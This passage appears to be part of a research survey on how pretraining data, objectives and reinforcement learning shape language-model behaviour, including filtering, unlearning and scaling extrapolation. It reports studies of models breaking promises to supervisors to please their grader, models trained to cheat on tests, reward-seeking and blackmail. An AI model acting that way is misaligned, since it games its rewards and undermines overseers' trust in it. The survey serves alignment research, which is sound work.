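Suppose a researcher trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, using the usual six operations per parameter per token. The other objective needs a second model of the same size to score the text, which adds two operations per parameter per token. If both runs use the same data, the run with the other objective takes a third more compute. If both use the same compute, it can train on only 15 billion tokens. Either way, there is no reason to expect the two trained models to be equally capable.

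A developer choosing an objective for a fixed budget should compare runs with equal compute. For someone asking why a model misbehaves, equal capability often matters more. For example, at equal compute, a model trained with the objective might misbehave 12% of the time and score 60 on a general test, while one trained without it misbehaves 6% of the time and scores 50. If the first model misbehaved only 7% of the time when its score was 50, then five points of the six-point gap appeared as its score rose from 50 to 60. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, make this comparison possible. However, a checkpoint from the middle of a run is saved while the learning rate is still high, so a separate, shorter run gives a cleaner comparison.

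Objectives also change the size of the updates. An objective that gives half the tokens no weight will usually produce smaller gradients, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Changing the learning rate can reverse a comparison between datasets, so researchers should tune it separately for each objective.

### Pretraining with human preferences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that considered how desirable the text was. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. In separate experiments, they tried to reduce toxic text, personal information and badly formatted Python code, scoring the training text automatically each time.

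The simplest alternative was filtering, which drops the worst documents. The most successful was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each piece of text according to its score. The model then trains to predict the text as usual. It still learns from the bad text, but it also learns which kind of text follows each marker. Users then put the "good" marker at the start of their prompts.

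Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and largely preserved their other abilities. Part of this reduction may come from the marker in the prompt, since the ordinary model received no equivalent request for good text. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the training objective and the marker. Developers want to know this combined effect because people would use the model with the marker, but the comparison doesn't show how the model would behave without it.

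Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the objective had to be used from the start. Some models began with ordinary pretraining and switched to conditional training for the last 1.6 billion tokens, about half of the total, or the last 330 million, about a tenth. The length of training stayed the same, and only the point at which the objective was introduced changed. The researchers then searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, reports that on these prompts, models trained conditionally throughout always did better than those that switched for the last 330 million tokens and tended to do better than those that switched halfway.

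Changing the objective late was therefore a poor substitute for changing it early, at least for models this small. The 330 million tokens of late training may have been too few, so the result doesn't show that late training always fails.

### When later training reverses an effect

The effect of pretraining data can look quite different after later training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) measured the effect of filtering toxic documents from the Pile. Removing about 9% of the data reduced toxicity or bias in the model's output by an average of 18% across three measures, and lowered its ability to recognise toxic text by only about 1%. For the pretrained model alone, these results suggest the filter works well.

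*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on ordinary web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from zero to a quarter of the data. The amount of ordinary text stayed the same, so the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer.

At first, models pretrained on data that included toxic text from 4chan produced more toxic text than the model pretrained without it. The paper then applied several methods for reducing toxicity, including one that shifts the model's internal activations away from toxic text while it generates. After that intervention, models that had seen a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than the model that had seen none.

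The paper's explanation is that models trained on more toxic text represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, so an intervention can suppress it without disturbing much else. This seems plausible and fits the small loss of recognition in the filtered models, but the benefit depends on the kind of intervention. Shifting activations relies directly on this separation, whereas reinforcement learning might not benefit as much. Adding toxic text also helped only up to a point, beyond which it could make toxicity harder to control.

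*Safety Pretraining* (2025) seems to recommend the opposite, because it tries to make the pretrained model safe before any later intervention. It combined filtering with rewritten web text, examples of refusals and tags on harmful content, much like the material that Sam and colleagues later introduced at different times. Under one instruction, the rewriting model had to write a conversation in which a parent covered all the original ideas with a middle-school-age child and explained why they were sensitive, without any sentence that would be harmful out of context. The full method reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%.

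The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both keep the harmful subject in the corpus, one as raw posts and the other mostly as explanation. Neither gives much evidence that deleting the subject makes an assistant safer. But a developer can't combine their numbers to choose between raw and rewritten text, because the models and tests differ. To make that choice, the developer would need to train base models on each kind of text and put them all through the same later stages.

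The same is true of stories about treacherous AI. A model that has never read one might blackmail less often after pretraining but be harder to train out of blackmail, because it has no clear idea what treachery by an AI looks like. To learn how the stories affect a finished assistant, researchers need to put both models in a pair through the later training stages that the target model will undergo. They can save money by keeping the two base models and trying several kinds of post-training on each.

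### How reinforcement learning can magnify a small difference

Including all the later stages is getting harder because reinforcement learning is no longer a short final step. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says that on balance it now takes more compute than pretraining. His example is Reflection AI's model Beam, which used 6,144 Nvidia chips for just under four weeks of pretraining and about 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning, roughly 1.7 times as much chip time.

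The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour just before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change greatly during training. Including how strongly the reward favoured the behaviour improved the predictions.

The report analyses GRPO, a common method that generates several answers to each prompt. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of answers with average advantage Ā, each batch increases its log weight by

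Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose answers with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher than the others. Advantages average to zero within a group, so Ā = (1 − π)g, and the push is κηg × π(1 − π). A behaviour found in 1% of answers gets only about a twenty-fifth of the push of one found in half of them, because training rarely has a chance to reward it.

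The table applies this rule to two hypothetical models, one pretrained without some text and one pretrained with it. A behaviour starts at a rate of 1% in the first model and 4% in the second, and reinforcement learning rewards it equally in both. The calculation treats training as continuous, in units where κηg is 1.

| Amount of reinforcement learning | Trained without the text | Trained with the text | Difference |
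|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| 30 | 1.4% | 48% | 47 |
| 110 | 61% | 98.6% | 38 |
| 200 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 0.6 |

Testing only the base models would suggest that the text is a minor influence. Testing after 30 units would suggest that it is the main cause, and testing after 200 would show almost no effect. Each conclusion would be correct for the models tested. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the same "rich-get-richer" pattern. Real training is more complicated because the reward for a behaviour changes as the model improves, but a three-point difference before reinforcement learning is not safe to ignore.

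### Comparing checkpoints of one run

Few developers will repeat a run of this size with a different reward, so researchers compare checkpoints from a single run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this for a run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. It tests whether the run made the model more inclined to do whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

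Such a tendency is hard to see, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To separate them, the researchers gave the model false beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on invented articles and papers. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that the user or developer prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two. The measure is

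grader gap = rate of the behaviour if the grader favours it − rate if the grader opposes it

In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises, grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
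| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Each rate comes from about 300 trials, so sampling error can't explain the difference between 16 and 78 points. Using two fine-tuned copies also mattered. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises, probably because they all discussed honesty. Comparing only one fine-tuned copy with the original checkpoint would have suggested that a grader who rewards finishing the task makes the model more honest.

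The same trend appeared for harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, averaged over 14 coding tests. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap changed much less, so the later checkpoints were probably not just better at absorbing documents.

A real model's true motives are unknown, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose motives they knew. The shorter *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it was trained to flatter. Another version, trained to cheat on tests, had a grader gap of 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. This last result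 compares the model with and without a short extra stage of training.

At each checkpoint in the o3 comparison, the two copies differ only in the documents, so the gap between them is good evidence that beliefs about the grader change what the model does. The early and late checkpoints differ in everything that happened between them, including reward, practice on tasks and gains in capability. The late model may side with the grader because this reward encouraged it to, or because any model this capable learns to work out what its grader rewards. Only another run with a different reward, compared at equal capability, could distinguish these explanations.

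Researchers can use checkpoints instead of a retrained model to study how and when a particular model changed. Comparing checkpoints from the same run also avoids some retraining noise, but it can't show how another run would have turned out. In an extreme example, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times and let it choose its own rewards. All the runs used the same prompts in the same order, yet one model ended up claiming human-like feelings, another sounded like a party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. An external grader should make runs much more similar, but researchers have to measure how much.

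*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 finding by applying the same method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the o3 run may have been unusual. The o3 finding also concerns checkpoints that had received no safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 would behave.

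### Which strategies training spreads

Exact comparisons are so expensive that a theory that predicts the result of reinforcement learning would be valuable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It tracks how common a trait (such as flattery or reasoning about the grader) is during training and measures the separate pressures that make it more or less common.

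Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out a closely related calculation in full. Let s be an answer's score for the trait and T the average score over all answers. Let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The first term, a covariance, is positive when training favours answers that have the trait. The second term accounts for changes in the same answer's score, which can happen if researchers measure the trait from the model's activations. This term is zero when the score depends only on the text.

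Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and an update makes these answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely. The covariance between flattery and this multiplier is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24%. This could happen even if flattery wasn't part of the reward, for example because flattering answers were also correct more often.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that learned arithmetic from questions that included a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. They varied how often the suggestion was right from 10% to 90%, added a control without suggestions, and trained three seeds in each of the six conditions. They matched the seeds so that the underlying problems were the same across conditions. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions came to influence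 the model's answers.

That is a good check of the measurements, but it can't predict a change in advance, because the equation is true by definition and computing ω requires the updated model. To make a prediction, a researcher might replace ω with the reward and check whether answers with the trait score higher. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows that this can get even the direction of the first change wrong, because training changes a model more easily in some ways than in others. A trait associated with low reward overall can still increase at first if it is associated with high reward in the directions where the model changes fastest.

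Whether a strategy spreads may also depend on how varied the training is. If the total compute stays the same, training on more kinds of task should favour strategies that work across all of them. A simple count shows why. Spread 1,000 updates over E tasks, and suppose that practice on one task is worth a fraction τ as much on each of the others. The effective practice at any one task is then

(1,000 / E) × (1 + τ(E − 1))

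With a single task, every strategy gets 1,000 updates of practice. With 100 tasks, a trick that helps on only one of them (τ = 0) gets 10, while a strategy that carries over half of its practice from other tasks (τ = 0.5) gets the equivalent of 505. Strategies that carry over include working out what the grader rewards, but also checking arithmetic and reading the instructions carefully, so training on varied tasks could make a model better behaved as well as worse.

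Researchers could test this prediction directly by fine-tuning a small model, with 1 billion parameters, to look for a description of the scoring rule and follow it in 2% of its answers. They would then train copies of the model with reinforcement learning on 1, 4, 16 or 64 kinds of task, using several seeds for each and the same total number of generated tokens. Following the rule would have to raise the reward by the same amount in every task at the start, so that adding tasks doesn't also change how much the strategy is rewarded. After training, the researchers would measure how often each model follows the scoring rule on new kinds of task when it conflicts with the user's request.

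A control version would include an equally noticeable description that is unrelated to the reward. If models trained on more varied tasks also follow that description more often, the prediction does not explain the result. The researcher should also compare the models at equal reward, because a model that splits its training across 64 tasks will have learned each one less well and may fall back on the scoring rule for that reason alone.

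Such runs take little compute. Each run by Soubki and colleagues generated 12,800 training answers. At 200 tokens per answer and ten operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly 1/9,000 of the compute needed to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. The actual saving is smaller because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, but a group with the resources to pretrain one small model can do dozens of these runs.

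## Predicting the effect of data in larger models

Even dozens of training runs on small models show only how the data affected those models. To estimate its effect on a larger target model, a researcher has to predict how the effect changes with size. Two common methods are ranking and curve fitting. Ranking means training models of one small size on each dataset, ordering the datasets by the results, and assuming that the order holds in larger models. Curve fitting means training models of several sizes, fitting a curve to the results, and extending it to the target model's size.

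For a with/without pair, ranking predicts only the direction of the effect. Curve fitting also predicts its size, which is more useful but much easier to get wrong. Suppose that removing stories about treacherous AI lowers the misalignment rate by 4 points at 100 million parameters and by 8 points at 1 billion. Ranking predicts that a model with 100 billion parameters would also misbehave less without the stories. Fitting a line that adds 4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters predicts a drop of 16 points.

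### Ranking across very different datasets

Khaddaj and colleagues used ten very different training sets. Six were samples of particular sources, such as arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia and Markdown files. The other four were web text chosen by selection methods, including one that they ran in reverse to pick the least helpful examples.

The reported close match between models with 57 million and 760 million parameters spans a 175-fold gap in compute. For the same comparison, an appendix lists the small models at 82 million parameters and the gap at 85-fold, so the gap tested may have been about half as large. The smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the largest, were worse predictors only on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions.

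Small models were informative even about tests they could not do. Some small models chose answers no better than chance on HellaSwag and COPA, but their losses still correlated with those of the 760-million-parameter models. This is encouraging for alignment researchers, whose small models often can't perform the behaviour they are studying.

However, a high correlation is easy to get when the datasets differ this much. Suppose that losses vary across the ten sets with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and that the errors in the small models' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The correlation is then above 0.99. If the losses on ten versions of a single corpus vary by only 0.02 nats and the errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.37. The errors would probably shrink as the datasets became more alike, but comparing datasets as different as Wikipedia and Markdown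 files can't show by how much.

Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers is closer to a with/without comparison. They removed different parts of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images. Some versions, for example, lacked up to a tenth of the images, chosen from those that seemed to matter most for one test image. They trained eight models on each version at two sizes, 0.7 million and 45 million parameters. For all four test images they examined, the large models' average results changed roughly linearly with the small models' average results. Averaging over eight models must have helped by removing much of the noise from retraining.

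Khaddaj and colleagues also computed attribution scores from small image models and used them to predict how the largest model would respond to different subsets of ImageNet. With models 1,000 times smaller, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. The small models' attribution scores were nearly as predictive as the large model's, but both predicted poorly. A better attribution method might depend more on model size, as they acknowledge.

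Attribution scores from smaller models always beat random selection for choosing a 760-million-parameter language model's training text. But the advantage began to shrink once the smaller model's training took only a quarter of the compute. So a correlation that holds across a 175-fold gap doesn't guarantee that data selection will work equally well across that gap.

### Counting correct decisions

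Magnusson and colleagues tested how often small models can be used to pick which of two corpora will produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. They compared all 300 pairs of their 25 corpora, judging the larger models by accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, averaged over three seeds. Choices based on 150-million-parameter models were correct for about 80% of the pairs, or about 240, compared with 150 expected by chance. Each of the smaller runs took about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

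Some of these corpora almost form with/without pairs. Four are versions of Dolma, a public text collection: one without code, one without code or mathematics, one without Reddit posts and one without instruction data. But the 80% figure also includes comparisons between corpora from quite different sources. Removing one part of a corpus usually changes a score less than switching to another corpus, so the success rate for with/without pairs is probably lower.

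The compute needed for a useful prediction also depends heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, Magnusson and colleagues could predict which corpus would be better with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only useful predictions came from partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter target models.

Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy made several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target model's compute.

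For mathematics, probabilities in small models still failed to predict the accuracy of large ones, but for more than 80% of pairs they did predict which large model would give correct solutions a higher probability. Similarly, the probability a small model gives a written threat might predict the probability a large model gives it, but not how often the large model would blackmail anyone.

### Why fitted curves did no better

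Ranking at one size must fail when one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. Curve fitting could in principle predict such a crossover. Magnusson and colleagues saw curves cross often, though they found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. Their standard method fits two equations to the smaller models:

loss = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b

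The first equation describes how the loss on a test falls with compute C, and the second converts that loss to accuracy. The other letters are constants that the researcher estimates for each corpus.

When they fitted these equations to every size below 1 billion parameters, the predicted accuracy at 1 billion was off by 3.1 points on average. The best of their eight variants was off by 2.6 points and the worst by 65. Many corpora differ by less than three points, so errors of this size can easily reverse their ranking. This is probably why the curves did no better than a single model size for the same compute, even though curves can allow for crossovers.

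Some of the error may cancel when we compare predictions for models trained with and without the data, because the same kind of curve will often overestimate both or underestimate both. A researcher trying to tell a two-point effect from a six-point one can't rely on this without checking it at a size where both models have been trained.

More flexible methods predict somewhat more accurately. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on records of earlier training runs to predict a model's accuracy later in training. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve. They argue that no simple formula can fit every task, because some improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse, even when the overall loss falls smoothly. But a network that learns from past runs may be bad at predicting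 a behaviour that nobody measured in those runs, such as blackmail.

### Removing medical text at several sizes

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured how the effect of one kind of text grows with model size, using loss because it is much easier to extrapolate than accuracy. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using more text for the larger models.

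At each size, they trained one model on all the data and another without the documents that a classifier judged to be medical. For two more models, they filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. With "loss masking", medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. With "removal", the model wasn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaced each one in the input.

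Labelling single tokens is difficult because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole corpus.

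The two kinds of filter leave very different text behind. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in them were medical. Just 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical passages throughout the rest of the corpus.

### Reading a slowdown off the loss curve

Rathi and Radford compared filters across model sizes by asking how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss on medical text. The table gives invented losses for four unfiltered models.

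| Training compute | Loss on medical text, unfiltered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.40 |
| 100 | 2.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 |

Suppose that a filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute has a medical loss of 3.12. An unfiltered model would reach that loss somewhere between 10 and 100 units. To find the point, the researcher draws a straight line between the two neighbouring models on a graph with logarithmic axes:

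log₁₀ C = 1 + ln(3.40 / 3.12) / ln(3.40 / 2.89) = 1.53

This gives C ≈ 34. The compute slowdown is 1,000 / 34, or about 30. As far as medicine is concerned, filtering has cancelled about 97% of the training. (The paper's appendix writes the ratio the other way up, which would give 1/30.)

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both filters became more effective as models grew. On medical text, the loss of filtered models fell more slowly with compute than that of unfiltered ones. If the unfiltered loss is proportional to C^(−α) and the filtered loss to C^(−β), with β smaller than α, then

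slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, for example, a hundred times more compute makes the slowdown ten times larger.

The same pattern appeared in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and the researchers measured how well the predictions correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both. Each model had only one seed, but the trend is more believable because it appears in two very different kinds of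 data.

### How much weight the factor of 7,000 can bear

If training text grows in proportion to parameters, the compute in Rathi and Radford's runs rises about 890-fold from 61 million parameters to 1.8 billion. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest run's compute would have only about 22 million parameters, fewer than any model in their main comparison. The figure of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extrapolating the loss curve below the smallest model measured, but the figure of 30 for document filtering is well within the measured range.

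Large slowdowns are also sensitive to small changes in loss, because loss falls slowly with compute. In the example above, raising the filtered model's loss by 0.1 nats increases the slowdown from 30 to 46. Retraining noise could cause part of such a change, so estimating a slowdown requires several seeds, as estimating a misalignment rate does.

The filtering method probably inflates the number too. Rathi and Radford measured medical loss on PubMed articles, counting only the medical tokens. A model trained with token filtering never learned to predict those tokens, so it may give them very low probabilities even where it could work out their meaning. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours the masking method for this reason, and they added other tests.

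To regain the unfiltered model's medical loss, the largest model with token removal needed about nine times as much fine-tuning as the one with document filtering, although its slowdown was more than 230 times as large. Token removal clearly took out more medical knowledge, but the slowdown alone greatly overstates how much more protection it gives.

Slowdowns from different papers may not be comparable either. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) calculate a "compute ratio" by finding the step in a single unfiltered run, with a model of the same size, at which the loss equalled the filtered model's. In their experiment with children's stories, one removed topic had a ratio of 0.65, meaning that the filtered model predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did after 65% of its training. A partly trained large model and a fully trained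 small one can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute, so this method can give a different slowdown from one that compares the filtered model with fully trained smaller models.

The result also depends on when filtering starts. Rathi and Radford found that, in models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A researcher who removes text only from midtraining therefore can't use the slowdown to estimate the effect of removing it from the beginning.

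### A cheap method that falls behind as models grow

Rathi and Radford also tested whether unlearning remains as effective as filtering as models get larger. They applied RMU, the activation-scrambling method, after pretraining at every size. They then fine-tuned all the models on medical papers until each reached the medical loss of an unfiltered model of the same size, using whichever learning rate reached that loss fastest.

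Larger models needed less of this fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute, but the share fell faster with RMU than with any filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, reversing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as reversing RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, RMU had looked the most effective. The RMU model's medical loss was about three times that of the model with token removal, but it dropped steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps.

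The comparison between RMU and filtering does not transfer from small models to larger ones. Anyone who ran it only in the smallest models would overestimate how well RMU holds up at 1.8 billion parameters, and the error would grow with size if the trend continues. The gap at the largest size is still fairly small when RMU is compared with document filtering, the more common way to train without some text.

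RMU's settings may explain some of the drift. Rathi and Radford updated three layers in every model, with the same learning rate and number of steps, so RMU changed 43% of the layers in their smallest model, which has 7, and 9% in their largest, which has 32. Updating a fixed share of the layers might work better in the larger models. Researchers who want to test a low-compute method at several sizes should decide beforehand how to scale its settings with model size, or they may be testing a badly tuned version of it.

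*DETER* found no such drift. RMU on top of document filtering kept its small advantage over filtering alone as the models grew. The results are compatible because the filter had already removed most medical documents from these models' training data. Fine-tuning still had to teach the models what the filter had removed, however quickly RMU's own effect wore off.

Even the finding that larger models relearn from a smaller share of their pretraining may depend on the experiment's design. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount and found that the share grew with size. If recovery took a million tokens at every model size, the share would shrink as models grew in Rathi and Radford's design but stay constant in Maiwald and colleagues'. Reporting the number of tokens along with the share would avoid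 this confusion.

Other low-compute methods also stay close to filtering as models grow. Roland and colleagues developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which gives each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, a small module during pretraining. Switching off a module approximates a model that never trained on that subject, so one training run can replace five runs on filtered data. GRAM stayed close to models trained on filtered data from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a roughly 10,000-fold range in compute. It resembles selective gradient masking, whose leakage also fell as models grew. Both methods act throughout pretraining, while RMU tries to undo what a model has already learned. This difference may explain why they hold up better than RMU at larger sizes.

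### From medical loss to blackmail

Nearly all of this evidence concerns loss, rankings or multiple-choice accuracy in models with at most a few billion parameters. But alignment researchers usually want to know how much some text changes the behaviour of a much larger assistant after post-training.

Rathi and Radford's results show how difficult it is to measure how filtering's effect on behaviour changes with model size. They could test medical answers only at 1.8 billion parameters, because their smaller unfiltered models did too badly for filtering to make a visible difference. At that size, the models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, and a judge rated their written answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer from these models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. These effects are large,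 but results from one size can't be used to predict the effect in a larger model.

Post-training adds effects that the loss doesn't predict. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Both filters had raised the loss on medical text, but token removal made the refusal training work better and document filtering made it work worse.

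The gap in training compute between these experiments and commercial models is also very large. Rathi and Radford's biggest runs took roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, if they used the customary 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Predictable Scale* (2025), training a leading model often takes more than 10²⁵, at least 25,000 times as much. An effect could keep growing as compute increases, but it could also shrink, as *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects for filters that select high-quality text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as open questions how filtering should scale with model size and how the contents of training data relate to the abilities that emerge.

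An invented example shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose that removing stories about treacherous AI lowers the misalignment rate by 6 points at 250 million parameters, 8 at 500 million and 10 at 1 billion. With six runs per arm at each size and a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, each effect has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A straight line fitted to these effects rises by 2 points with each doubling in size. Extending it to 64 billion parameters gives a predicted effect of 22 points, with a 95% range from 5 to 39.

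The direction of the effect is much more certain than how it changes with model size. The effect averages 8 ± 2 points over the three sizes, but the slope could be anywhere from −0.4 to 4.4 points per doubling, so the data also fit an effect of 8 points at any model size.

Adding three runs per arm at 4 billion parameters would narrow the prediction for the large model from ±17 points to about ±9, but would take seven times as much compute in total. Spending the same compute on more seeds at the three original sizes would narrow it to about ±6, but this is the better choice only if the effect follows a straight line beyond 1 billion parameters.

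## When the effect changes with model size

Extrapolating from small models to a large one works only if the effect keeps changing in the same way as models grow. Quality filtering, which removes web pages that look badly written, repetitive or uninformative, is a well-measured case where this condition fails. It helps small models, but large ones can do better without it.

### A choice that reverses with compute

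For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, researchers at Stanford took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on this text, often for many passes. They also made five filtered versions of the smallest sample, each keeping between 2% and 50% of it. They measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections of text.

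At 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered samples gave a lower loss than the unfiltered sample, even after 100 billion tokens of training. At 330 million parameters and above, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered ones after enough training. A filtered sample is smaller, so a model runs through it sooner, and the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens. But extreme scarcity isn't the whole explanation, because the unfiltered sample also beat a set of 100 million tokens that had passed that filter. The paper suggests that a large model has enough capacity to handle bad text separately, while a small one has to use the same weights for everything.

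Larger unfiltered samples needed more training before they gave better results than their filtered versions. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a 670-million-token sample to reach that point, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. For an open collection of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, the paper estimates that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near 10³⁰ training operations, about 2,000 times its estimate for today's leading models.

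The paper's two assumptions give similar estimates, but both extend the measured trend to a corpus 24,000 times larger. The assumptions also imply very different models. With four passes over the text, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. With 600 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for 42 passes.

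A large model could still be affected by text about weapons or treacherous AI. Quality filtering aims to improve predictions of ordinary text, whereas removing a capability aims to worsen predictions on one subject. The larger models in this study learned something even from pages with their words in random order, so models like them should learn a good deal from a clear account of virology. That fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering medical text had a larger effect in larger models, with a slowdown of up to 7,000-fold.

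The paper also predicts that false statements will do harm in large models. Its appendix gives a simple theory in which a well-trained large model assigns each continuation a probability equal to its share among similar training examples. Suppose that 70% of stories about an AI facing shutdown show it turning on its makers. The model would then assign treachery a 70% probability in such a story, however many parameters it had. A filter that removed 90% of the treacherous stories and, by mistake, 10% of the others would lower this to 7 / (7 + 27), or about 21%.

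On factual questions, web pages with the right answer mostly outnumber those with wrong ones. A search of Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects found that at least ten times as many supported the right answer as contradicted it. Stories about well-behaved AI may not outnumber stories about badly behaved AI in the same way.

### False reversals

Which filter works best can also depend on the measure. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on web text that a classifier had selected for its resemblance to a high-quality collection. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC Easy. But for some collections, models trained on the strictest selections had higher loss on the high-quality text itself than a model trained on unfiltered web text. A researcher who measured loss at one model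 size and accuracy at another could therefore attribute a reversal to size when the change of measure caused it.

Poor tuning can have the same result. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many random combinations of training settings at each model size. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could see no trend with size when they kept four combinations per size, but the trend was accurate when they kept 256. An effect that appears only in the smallest models may therefore come from badly chosen settings. Retuning both arms at sizes on either side of the apparent reversal is a sensible check.

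An effect often shrinks before a real reversal. In the Stanford experiments, the larger the models were, the earlier in training those trained on unfiltered text caught up with those trained on filtered text. If the advantage of removing some text shrinks with model size or longer training, a researcher shouldn't assume that removing it will still help in the target model.

### The number of documents or their share

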